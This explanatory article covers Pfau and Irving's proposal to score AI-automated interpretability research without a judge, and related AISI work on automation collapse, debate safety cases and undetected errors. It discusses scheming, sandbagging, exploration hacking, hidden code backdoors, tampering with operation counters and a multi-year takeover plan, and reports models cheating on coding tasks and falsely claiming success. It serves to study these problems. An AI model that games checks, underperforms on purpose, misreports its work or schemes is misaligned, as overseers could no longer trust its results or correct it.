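# Pfau and Irving on when automated alignment research can be trusted: the interpretability case study

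## What did Pfau and Irving argue, and why did AISI ask the question?

Automated alignment research is research, done largely by AI systems, on making AI systems safe and well-intentioned. In *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (March 2025), Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, asked which parts of this research AI could take over. They chose interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, as their case study. They argued that AI systems will probably be able to do interpretability research, because a fixed procedure can check progress without anyone having to judge it. But they cautioned that methods from a straightforward version of this automation may be usable only on safety problems with a well-specified objective.

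The question matters because, if human-level AI arrives soon, people may not finish the safety work in time, and a good deal may depend on whether AI can do it. Much of the field already counts on AI doing this work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a later AISI paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call automated alignment "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligent AI. Automated alignment research was one of three parts of OpenAI's strategy, as described in the essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. The aim was only to align a system capable enough to make more alignment progress than people can. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* builds on an earlier essay in which he urged people to try extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment.

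Pfau and Irving also argue that automated interpretability is most valuable if it becomes feasible while developers can still keep AI systems in check by behavioural means, because developers can then use its products in stronger methods for later systems. This is why their argument includes a forecast of 2027 to 2030.

Pfau and Irving make no such prediction for other parts of alignment, such as corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) and power-seeking (a tendency to gather influence and resources beyond what a task calls for). Research on either has to turn a rough concept into an exact one, and until somebody does that, nobody can write down a metric for scoring candidate answers. Pfau and Irving argue that nobody should assume a field will be automated on the same timescale as interpretability without a specific argument that it is open to automation.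 They do not conclude that AI will never do such work, and they hoped that further thought would turn up other fields that are open to automation.

The case study is mainly an argument about which research AI can automate. It bases trust on what people can verify. If a fixed procedure can test the product of the research, people can rely on that product for what the test covers, but they need some further reason to trust it beyond that.

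The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 21 March 2025. It is listed on the author pages of both Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Pfau, of its alignment team, but the text is largely in the first person singular and its probability estimates read as one person's. In 2026 the two co-founded a new alignment organisation, according to its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*.

### The concepts behind the argument

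A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. When the model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. White-box methods use the weights or activations, while behavioural methods use only the inputs and outputs that a user would see.

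Two white-box tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, come up often. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict one property, such as how confident the model is in its answer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name.

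In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. Pfau and Irving propose to treat interpretability research itself this way, with a reward that rises when an AI researcher's methods help to predict a model's behaviour on tasks the researcher has never seen. The standard hazard is overfitting to the metric, where a system under enough pressure to raise its score will find ways of doing so that have little to do with what the score was supposed to measure. If the score comes from a judge, human or AI, the easiest way to raise it may be to learn the judge's blind spots. Pfau and Irving therefore emphasise automatic verification, which means checking a result by a fixed procedure, with no judge whose errors a system could exploit.

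Many of these tools are eventually meant to target scheming. Bowkis and colleagues use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

### An unusually broad sense of "interpretability"

Interpretability research usually aims to understand how models work. Naseem's (2026) survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes mechanistic interpretability as the systematic study of how neural networks implement algorithms. Pfau and Irving use the term "interpretability" more broadly, for any white-box method that improves on behavioural baselines. Suppose a program reads a model's weights and estimates, faster than trial and error would, how much the model's performance could improve with better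 prompting. That program would count even if nobody could understand how it works.

This definition makes the case for automation much easier, because a computer can measure whether one method predicts better than another, whereas deciding whether a person now understands the model takes judgement. It also changes what the conclusion is about. In the discussion under the post, a reader from Timaeus, an alignment research group, said some people might accept this as a path to automating some kind of research, but not interpretability, because the resulting description of the model need not be readable by people. The post's author agreed that the output might not be an interpretability method in the current sense, but thought the word still fit because the method has to parse the model's weights and a separate, fixed AI model has to be able to use the description without further training. Another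 reader worried that a better score might not make models more comprehensible to humans. Under this definition it need not, so the optimistic half of the thesis is less encouraging for anyone who wants automation to give people insight into AI models.

Pfau and Irving also assume AI systems roughly as capable as research scientists at the leading AI companies on well-scoped tasks that take a person a month. They expect automation to come gradually but discuss only the endpoint, when AI has taken over the whole research pipeline.

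### "Automation collapse"

Five months before the case study, Irving had written about automated safety research from a more sceptical angle. Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024), in *Automation collapse*, start from the idea of a safety algorithm, a procedure that takes in data and puts out safe, highly capable AI systems. They distinguish three levels of automation in developing one:

1. People write the algorithm and AI fills in the details. Language models that write explanations for a network's individual neurons are an example.
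2. AI writes the algorithm, and people check it by looking at experiments on the systems it produces.
3. AI writes the algorithm, and people check the algorithm and the reasoning behind it as well as the experiments.

Pfau and Irving leave out a further level, deference, at which people trust the AI to know when it is right. They leave it out because it requires a more capable AI than automation plans normally start with.

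Pfau and Irving argue against relying on AI-written algorithms that people check only by experiment. For example, an AI agent, the controller, might work in a research environment where it can generate data, sample from models and launch training runs. The models it produces are then evaluated, perhaps with honeypots, which are situations built to bring out bad behaviour. If the models pass, there are two ways to justify believing that they are safe. Somebody could work out afterwards what the controller did and why its models ought to be safe, but that is already checking the reasoning. Otherwise, somebody must have good grounds for thinking that the controller, environment and evaluation together would catch an unsafe result. That person has in effect written a safety algorithm by hand and left the details to AI, so the more automated scheme reduces to the less automated one and needs the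 same safety argument.

An imperfect evaluation might be good enough because the controller puts only limited pressure on it, but Irving, Korbak and Hilton answer that people must then explain why the limit is low enough for the metrics to stay reliable. That explanation has to address several known problems. Steps that each look safe to a human may add up to an unsafe whole. A model may detect a flaw in a piece of reasoning but be unable to show it to its supervisors. People may also make consistent errors, so that asking the same question differently gets the same wrong answer.

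Checking the AI's reasoning avoids the collapse but makes the humans' job harder. In one of the three authors' examples, a controller searches through paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one makes a mostly aligned model misbehave, and presents this as a sign of misalignment. To reject this evidence, a reviewer has to understand how the controller found the prompt and what would make such a case realistic. The authors do not consider collapse a reason to give up on automation, which might still speed the work up a great deal. But they recommend asking whether a less automated version would be enough, because it is easier to analyse and contain, and weaker models could run it sooner.

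A commenter made a more general point: evidence that a process yields safe models comes either from its specification or from its outputs, and evidence from outputs still requires an argument for why they show safety. That seems right, and it applies beyond the original post. Even when people check an argument that an AI wrote and accept it, somebody still needs grounds for thinking that they can tell whether it is sound.

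Interpretability research differs somewhat because, as another commenter noted, it usually explains an existing model, whereas a safety algorithm produces a new one. If researchers claim only that an AI-written interpretability method predicts certain behaviours well, experiments on unseen tasks test that claim directly. The collapse argument applies again once somebody uses the method to certify a model as safe, because they are then using success on the test tasks to support a conclusion about safety, which those tasks don't directly test.

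### The alignment team's agenda

UK AISI's alignment team was new in the spring of 2025. It works on the danger that developers lose control of highly intelligent systems, and AISI thinks the gap between AI capabilities and the measures to contain them is growing fast. AISI described the team's research agenda in detail on 7 May 2025. The agenda is organised around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe in a given setting. The team sketches the argument a developer would have to make for an alignment proposal, leaving holes where nobody can yet support a step. It then tries to turn the holes into well-defined problems for specialists in fields such as complexity theory or game theory, and to fund their work.

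In a talk published two weeks earlier, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) placed this approach between relying on experiments alone and full verification. Experiments cannot cover every case in advance, and full verification, which means proving that a model meets a specification on every input, looks too hard. The team instead seeks asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process with enough resources (human data, training time, network capacity) ends in a system with a desired property. It wants to combine these proofs with evidence that actual training has come close to that result.

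Honesty was the first property AISI chose. A dishonest system could hide information that matters for safety, and honesty is easier to define precisely than most other alignment goals. An honest system could also research the rest of alignment without the risk of sabotaging the work.

The worked example followed a day later. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research, on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. To prevent this the company trains it through debate: two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides between them, and the training rewards them accordingly. The safety case then needs four claims:

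1. Training has brought the systems close to the best possible play.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Training continues during deployment and keeps the error rate below a bound, ε.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

The last claim depends on how the company deploys the agent. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of such a low-stakes setting from earlier work by Paul Christiano. If ρ is the most value that any single decision can lose, and *k* is the delay before retraining corrects the system, stakes are low when ρ*k* is small compared with everything at risk. With a perfect training objective, the total loss relative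 to an aligned system over *T* steps can then stay within the order of ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per step shrinks as *T* grows.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. Human judges may err systematically, and a dishonest debater may win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The gap most relevant to interpretability is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling this out will take new white-box techniques. The team's leading safety argument would therefore probably need better interpretability tools, which gave AISI a practical reason to ask whether AI could build them.

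They also expect work on debate to be useful if AI companies come to rely mainly on automated alignment, partly because understanding alignment better would help people evaluate the solutions that AI proposes. But UK AISI wrote in the agenda that although honesty may be necessary for trusting automated alignment research, it is not sufficient, because an AI researcher could be honest and wrong. The debate sketch partly addresses this problem by defining honesty as giving correct answers, but a paper made up of true statements could still mislead. The team therefore wanted separate safety case sketches for automated alignment, and research on which alignment problems people can safely hand to AI agents. By May 2025 it had published one post on automating alignment research, the case study on interpretability.

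## How could AI-made interpretability research be scored without a judge?

To train an AI system to do interpretability research, developers need a score that rises when the research gets better and that a computer can work out by itself. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* makes three claims about such a score:

1. A successful interpretability method saves time on downstream tasks, compared with behavioural methods. A downstream task is a practical question about a model's behaviour, such as how well the model could do with the best possible prompt.
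2. People can find a range of these tasks without first making progress in interpretability. The tasks then supply a training environment and a reward for an AI researcher.
3. Developers can optimise the AI researcher for its results on held-out tasks, which it has never seen. This puts interpretability in roughly the same class as the problems in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems with automatic scores, where progress is predictable as computing power grows.

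Much depends on whether people can find the tasks now. If writing them required a better theory of neural networks, automation would have to wait for the progress it was supposed to bring. The comparison with RE-Bench is looser, because Pfau and Irving expect the interpretability problem to have a time horizon 100 to 10,000 times longer than RE-Bench's problems. They propose to extrapolate from the variation within RE-Bench. That is a long way to extrapolate, but a mistake would weaken the forecast of when automation arrives more than the claim that a score is possible.

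### The reward and the tasks

Pfau and Irving define the reward, R, as

R = Eₜ [ Rₜ ( Eₓ [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

I is the interpretability method, a piece of code. Before anyone reveals a task, I processes the weights and activations of the target model, M, and produces v, a stored interpretation of M. This might be a trained sparse autoencoder or a map of the network's circuits (groups of components that together carry out some computation). t is a task from a distribution of tasks, x is an input from that task, and I(x, t, v) is what the method produces for that input using v. Eₓ averages over inputs, Rₜ is the scoring rule that turns the result into a reward for task t, and Eₜ averages over tasks.

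Each task concerns only M's inputs and outputs, so two networks with different weights but identical behaviour would have the same correct answers. This means nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a correct explanation of a network's internals.

A good task takes a lot of work to answer by watching the model's behaviour but little work to check, and interpretability could in principle speed up answering it. Pfau and Irving don't think anyone has to confirm that each task meets all three conditions. If behaviour alone gives the answer easily, or if interpretability can't help, the task contributes little and training takes longer. If an answer takes too much work to check, developers can drop the task automatically. The tasks don't have to be related to safety.

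One proposed task is to determine how much each solved example in a prompt helps the model. The measure is the example's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the examples could be added. Calculating this exactly requires running the model with every subset of the examples, which means 1,024 subsets for ten examples and over a million for twenty. If the model is writing code, test cases can score each run, so the calculation needs no judge. A method that could infer each example's influence from the model's activations might avoid most of those runs.

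In another task, the method must predict which of several training samples would improve the model most. In a third, it is given a question and the model's response, and must find the first word or word fragment at which the model's confidence in its final answer passes 90%. Researchers could check that prediction by training a separate classifier or searching over prompts. This check is less definitive than a set of test cases, because the classifier only estimates the model's confidence.

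The correct answers to such tasks can come from brute-force searches that take a lot of compute. Developers run each search only once and can then test any number of methods against the result, so checking each method still takes little compute. But they have to guard against methods that fit the stored answers by chance.

The remaining job is to produce enough tasks. Pfau and Irving expect that about 25 will be enough for separate training, validation and test sets, but they don't show how they got that number.

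### The protocol

The protocol imitates the scientific method, in which a theory built on one class of observations has to make predictions that could fail in a different setting. Besides the target model M, it uses a research agent, M1, which develops methods, and an execution agent, M2, which applies them. One round goes like this:

1. M1 works on the training tasks and produces a method, I.
2. I runs on M, and the system stores the interpretation v. The cost of this step does not count against the method.
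3. M2 attempts a held-out task without the method. The system records how well M2 does and how many arithmetic operations it uses.
4. M2 attempts the same task with I and v, and the system records the same two quantities.
5. Rₜ converts the differences into a reward, which rises with the accuracy gained and with the operations saved.
6. When M2 has been through all the held-out tasks, the system averages the rewards, keeps I if it is the best method so far, and updates M1's parameters.

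Accuracy alone would be a poor score because M2 could generally solve the held-out tasks without any interpretability, given enough computation. The method helps M2 solve them faster.

Ignoring the resources used in step 2 makes sense if many tasks share one interpretation, as many studies can share one sparse autoencoder. But it also means a method could use that step to run M on an enormous number of prompts and store the results, which would be behavioural testing done in advance. Held-out tasks limit this loophole because the method can't use them to choose which results to store. Pfau and Irving also suggest that the reward might favour shorter interpretations to guard against other unhelpful outcomes, and this would penalise a giant table of results too.

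Task-specific linear probes score poorly under this protocol because a probe for a property that mattered in a training task usually won't help with a different task. Pfau and Irving accept that a probe that works across tasks, such as one that reads out the model's confidence on any subject, could earn some reward. They think it should, because whoever chose its labels has found real structure in the activations.

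Pfau and Irving rule out an AI judge as a target for optimisation because M1 could exploit its blind spots, even though a judge would allow many more tasks, including ones with no fixed answer. Without a judge, developers may be unable to optimise directly for finding situations in which a model would misbehave, since something has to recognise the misbehaviour.

In the protocol's pseudocode, M1 never sees the held-out tasks, but the system uses the scores on them both to update M1 and to choose the best method. Over many rounds, information about those tasks leaks into M1 through the reward, and the winning method's score will tend to be too high. A fair final test needs separate tasks that were used for neither step, as the mention of separate validation and test sets implies. Splitting 25 tasks evenly three ways would leave about eight for that test, so one or two unusual tasks could change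 the result.

In the discussion under the post, the reader from Timaeus who questioned the word "interpretability" also asked how M2, if it never changes, can use a new kind of interpretation that M1 invents. Pfau answered that it does matter that M2 stays fixed. He compared M1 to a researcher who develops methods and M2 to one who works on applications and datasets, and said a good method holds up when the second researcher brings new applications and stronger baselines.

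The exchange also showed that the original pseudocode gave M2 no access to M. Pfau agreed that M2 should have some, perhaps a limited number of queries, though he thought the scheme might work without any. The corrected pseudocode lists M as an input only for the run with the interpretation. The baseline run needs the same access, or part of the measured gain will come from querying M rather than from interpretability.

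The Timaeus reader found the basic idea plausible. M does well on many tasks because it combines general skills, so an interpretation that captures those skills should help predict its performance on new tasks. Penalizing M2's computation also indirectly encourages simpler interpretations.

### Putting different savings on one scale

Tasks differ enormously in how much computation they take, and this makes the savings hard to add up. Suppose a method helps with two held-out tasks as follows (the numbers are invented):

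| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations without the method | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations with the method | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Operations saved | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Share of the original cost saved | 90% | 99% |
| Factor by which the cost falls | 10 | 100 |

The method does better on task B, but it removes about 900 times more operations on task A. The pseudocode's penalty is linear in the number of operations, so without a correction task A would determine almost all of the reward. Cutting a further 1% of A's remaining operations would remove 10¹⁵, as many as B originally required in total. Training would then push M1 towards methods that work well on A, regardless of how they perform on B.

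Each Rₜ therefore needs a normalising term. Scoring by the share of the original operations saved gives A 0.90 and B 0.99, which hides most of the method's advantage on B. A logarithmic score would give A one point and B two, but it would also value each further tenfold cut equally, even when hardly any operations were left to save. The reward also has to set how much accuracy a given saving in computation is worth. Pfau and Irving concede that the scaling might work only when precisely tuned, and that finding it by experiment could take too many resources. In that case the approach might need theoretical progress after all.

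### Scoring the explanation itself

Pfau and Irving call their approach the generalisation frame, because it rewards a method for working on new tasks. Their alternative, the regularisation frame, follows the programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. It scores an explanation by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained, and fewer bits are better. If somebody found a general enough form of this measure, they could use it to compare very different styles of interpretability on equal terms, and developers might then need only one downstream task.

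ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes one such measure, called surprise accounting. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how much had to "work out" for no apparent reason, to the surprise that remains once one has the explanation. Both are measured in bits. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

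With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, and the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

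These totals depend on which alternatives are assumed possible beforehand. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only because the example assumes that each such gate is either an AND or an OR, and a trained neural network has no obvious list of such alternatives. Pfau and Irving prefer the generalisation frame largely because it doesn't require anyone to fix the right notion of simplicity first. It may need no theoretical breakthrough, since the reward only has to favour useful methods over useless ones in practice.

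ARC's own experience gives this preference some support. ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, in January 2026. The largest of these that it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It had also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, without fully understanding it. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation had no clear definition of "mechanistic", a central term in its agenda, and did not fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it.

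ARC has meanwhile moved towards a test much like the one Pfau and Irving proposed. It still uses surprise accounting as its standard for full understanding, but in practice it now compares an estimate's error with the computation used, with random sampling as the baseline. For example, ARC studied a ten-parameter network that picks the smaller of two numbers. It calculated the network's error rate, about 1 in 13,000, from the weights in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

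ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the comparison as a conjecture. Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable short explanation of the network, an algorithm that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well in about the same time. The first version of the conjecture was flawed because the explanation could contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC judged the algorithm by its average error over randomly chosen questions about the network, since an explanation of limited length cannot contain all the answers. Held-out tasks serve the same purpose for Pfau and Irving, although their tasks can differ from one another much more than ARC's questions do.

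In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd turned this into a contest with a score that needs no judge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a randomly initialised network and estimates the average output of each neuron over random inputs. A very large sampling run supplies the reference answers. For each network, the score is

error × max(0.5, C/B)

where error is the mean squared error in the final layer, C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. For a network 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep, AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* puts the cost of sampling to 1% accuracy at about 10 billion operations, and the cost of a simple method based on the weights at about 1 million for similar accuracy.

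Dividing by the budget puts resource use on a common scale, but somebody still has to decide how much to reward savings. With the floor at 0.5, contestants gain nothing by using less than half the budget. *Problem Setup* gives the floor as 0.1, which would reward savings down to a tenth of the budget. The final ranking uses fresh networks from a private random seed, so the contest has the untouched test set that Pfau and Irving's pseudocode lacks. A computer can generate new networks with very little effort, but new downstream tasks are harder to come by because somebody has to think of each one.

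ARC encourages contestants to use language models and says it now looks possible to make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". It also warns that its operation counter is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory, and makes contestants responsible for ensuring their entries don't do this. Pfau and Irving's reward also depends on counting operations, so even if a fixed procedure replaced the judge, developers would have to prevent the research agent from tampering with the counter.

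## For which safety purposes could the results be relied on?

A method that wins on held-out tasks predicts certain facts about a model's behaviour more efficiently than behavioural testing does. How much that helps with safety depends on what sort of method wins. In *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, Pfau and Irving suppose that the optimisation works and yields algorithms far better than any that people have developed. They divide what might come out into five outcomes:

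| Outcome | Credence | What it would offer for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full decompilation | 5% | Almost a solution to alignment |
| A substantial causal decomposition | 35% | A general map of the network, useful for control and perhaps for alignment |
| A bag of task-specific readers | 25% | Predictions on particular tasks, but little insight for human researchers |
| Purely functional optimisation wins | 15% | Stronger ways to draw out behaviour, with no account of the internals |
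| Something else | 20% | Unclear |

Each credence is roughly the probability that, after the first successes, progress stalls at that level for a year. One outcome can therefore lead to another, and Pfau and Irving suspect that purely functional optimisation will come first.

Full decompilation means translating the weights into something like source code, in concepts that match the ones people use. A substantial causal decomposition finds new kinds of structure, perhaps generalisations of today's features and circuits, but leaves some of the network's performance unexplained, about as much as a tenfold increase in computation would add. A bag of readers is a collection of small networks that each extract the answer to one kind of question. They may predict well, but they share no level of analysis for people to build on.

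If functional optimisation wins, methods that search over or steer the model's behaviour beat interpretability on every reward. Such methods would have to go well beyond existing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They would have to learn how the model behaves in general, while a jailbreak search usually aims at one target string at a time.

If the results fall short of full decompilation, Pfau and Irving still see a clear use for them in control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. They are less sure the results would be useful for alignment itself. They put only 40% probability on the two outcomes that break the whole network into parts, even assuming the optimisation succeeds.

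Pfau and Irving think that surprise accounting, or perhaps just a penalty on the length of the stored interpretation, might prevent the bag of readers and stop functional optimisation from winning. Storing a separate reader for every kind of question takes more space with each new kind, while a description of structure that many questions share is stored only once. The penalty would also count against an optimiser that stores many learned tricks for steering the model, but it would do little against a compact search procedure that stores almost nothing about the network. Surprise accounting might work better there because it also penalises whatever the explanation leaves unexplained.

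### Applying the method to a new safety task

Pfau and Irving concentrate on the 35% outcome, which they consider the most likely. Human researchers could learn from the new structures, but Pfau and Irving set this use aside because it might take more than a year. Developers could use the results sooner by running the method on a safety task of the same form as its training tasks, or by applying other tools to the decomposition of the network.

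Pfau and Irving's example of direct use is "eliciting bad contexts", a problem from Irving, Bloom and Korbak's *Eliciting bad contexts* (January 2025). Suppose an AI agent behaves well in one context but would insert a backdoor into code in a related one. The task is to find the second context starting from the first, so that developers learn of the bad behaviour before it happens. This would help against exploration hacking in debate, for example. Developers could occasionally use a lot of compute to search for the counterarguments that a model avoids, then use the results to train a model that needs less compute.

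Irving, Bloom and Korbak expected the search to require white-box methods, although anyone could confirm a success from the model's outputs. They said no approach worked yet. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for such searches, improved on earlier white-box methods but found that the methods still needed to get better at complex triggers that span several words or word fragments.

The task has the right form for direct use because it concerns only inputs and outputs. But at the necessary scale, an AI judge would have to identify the bad outputs. With enough optimisation, the search will find inputs whose outputs the judge wrongly classifies as bad, so overfitting is a problem again. Irving gave an analogy from Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A model that trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's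 weaknesses and then loses badly to a stronger one.

Direct use could still be useful if developers stopped running the method before the judge became unreliable, but Pfau and Irving don't know how much optimisation the judge could withstand.

Even with a perfect judge of outputs, finding a bad context would prove little because, as a commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* pointed out, enough optimisation over the input can make a language model say nearly anything. The search needs to show whether the model would behave badly of its own accord, on inputs that nobody designed to break it. A co-author of the post agreed that this was a real obstacle and had no full definition to offer. Another commenter suggested searching only among plausible inputs, which would help but would require a measure of plausibility that the search could not exploit.

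Some direct uses of the results don't depend on the judge. In one game that Pfau and Irving propose, a red team alters a model so that it underperforms on certain kinds of input, and a blue team develops white-box methods to counteract alterations it has not seen. The correct answer is known from the start because the red team knows what it changed. The remaining doubt is whether a model that came to underperform without being deliberately altered would look the same inside.

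They also suggest a use in control. When a model, M, produces a suspicious output, developers might want a replacement from a modified model, M′, that does the task equally well but otherwise behaves as differently and as randomly as possible. In symbols, they would optimise

D(M(x) ‖ M′(x)) + H(M′(x)), subject to M and M′ earning the same reward,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and H is entropy, a measure of randomness. A covert plan that depended on particular outputs would then be harder to carry out. Finding a suitable M′ for every new task would normally cost too much, and a good interpretability method might make it affordable.

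### Using only the decomposition

Developers could also keep the map of the network and drop the tasks that produced it. They would then be relying on the map to transfer, because the reward favoured structures useful for the training and held-out tasks, and the safety question may involve different structures.

Pfau and Irving's favourable example is distinguishing sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from random failure. One of the proposed training tasks is to estimate how well a model could do with the best possible prompt. To do this quickly, a method needs to find the parts of the network that hold capabilities the model isn't currently showing. Those parts should also behave differently when a model sandbags. Researchers could then apply existing anomaly detection methods to them, for instance by estimating which patterns of activity are normal, or by changing a component and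 observing the effect.

The overlap is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would be enough. Detecting sandbagging is hard with today's tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that a team of investigators could not reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. Linear probes showed promise but also raised false alarms.

The unfavourable example is scheming towards a long-term goal. If the goal lies ten times further ahead than anything in the inputs AI researchers used to develop the method, the reward would not have favoured a compact description of how the model represents that goal. The decomposition could then omit that representation and still score well on every held-out task.

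Developers can't rule out this case by training models only on short tasks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving rejected the argument that a model trained on tasks of a week or a month would never learn to pursue a takeover lasting years. The model might write the plan within a week, then carry it out in steps shorter than a week. If so, a decomposition built from short inputs might include the planning skills, which short tasks also use, but miss the goal the model uses them for.

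### Errors that nobody detects

Fourteen months after the case study, Pfau and Irving made a more pessimistic argument about automated alignment in a paper with two AISI colleagues (Bowkis et al.). They consider a plan in which AI agents and human researchers together estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is scheming. They call this estimate an overall safety assessment. If it is favourable, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis et al. assume that the first agent is not scheming, so nobody is sabotaging the research, and they set aside the case where the research fails and everyone knows it. The remaining danger is that the research looks successful but is wrong.

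Pfau and Irving trace this danger to hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and which people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people get it right even if they can't say how. Deciding what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one is much harder to supervise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence, and later experiments and theory showed that they were wrong. Alignment researchers may not discover a similar mistake before an overly optimistic assessment leads to the deployment of a misaligned system.

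Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from 2026 as evidence that current systems already produce flawed work: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that AI agents make errors under pressure, but they are weaker evidence that the errors will escape notice, since people caught these ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

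The assessment can also go wrong even when every result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and nobody has noticed. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent results would raise the odds against scheming to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and so lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose that there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then

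0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

which is about fifty times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change it.

Choosing a few key papers would simplify the correlations, but the conclusions would then depend on whoever chooses them. Interpretability results from a single automated method would be especially prone to correlated errors. If the method's decomposition omits some part of the network, every conclusion drawn from it may be wrong in the same way.

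### Two remedies and what they lack

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. The first is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on a similar task that they can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then be good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the agent learns to predict the results of flawed tests. To confirm that the skill has carried over, developers would need either a way to evaluate the harder task, which they lacked in the first place, or a theory that predicts how AI systems generalise, which nobody has in enough detail.

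Irving distrusts generalisation partly because of his own experience. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He accepts that better models may generalise better, but doesn't think anyone should rely on generalisation as much as AI companies do.

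The second remedy is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise work they can't judge unaided. A protocol such as debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones, people judge those, and the protocol combines their answers. Bowkis and colleagues find that some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. They also find that existing protocols lack a good way to combine uncertain, correlated answers, so the protocols can't yet handle the ten papers.

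Debate also has the problem of arguments whose flaw neither side can find. In the interview, Irving traced this problem to experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The experimenters had found and fixed several earlier problems with the rules, but they couldn't fix this one, and Irving said there was still no good solution.

Much of this applies to the case study, although a fixed procedure scores its research. Bowkis and colleagues include white-box probes, honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models among the proxies people use to infer whether a model is aligned. If an automated method finds no sign of deliberate underperformance in a new model, somebody still has to decide whether it would have detected every important kind of underperformance and how far its result should lower the estimated risk,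 however well it did on held-out tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a similar limit to its own results, which cover only tasks that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure and may not extend to open-ended research.

### How much of the work is hard to check?

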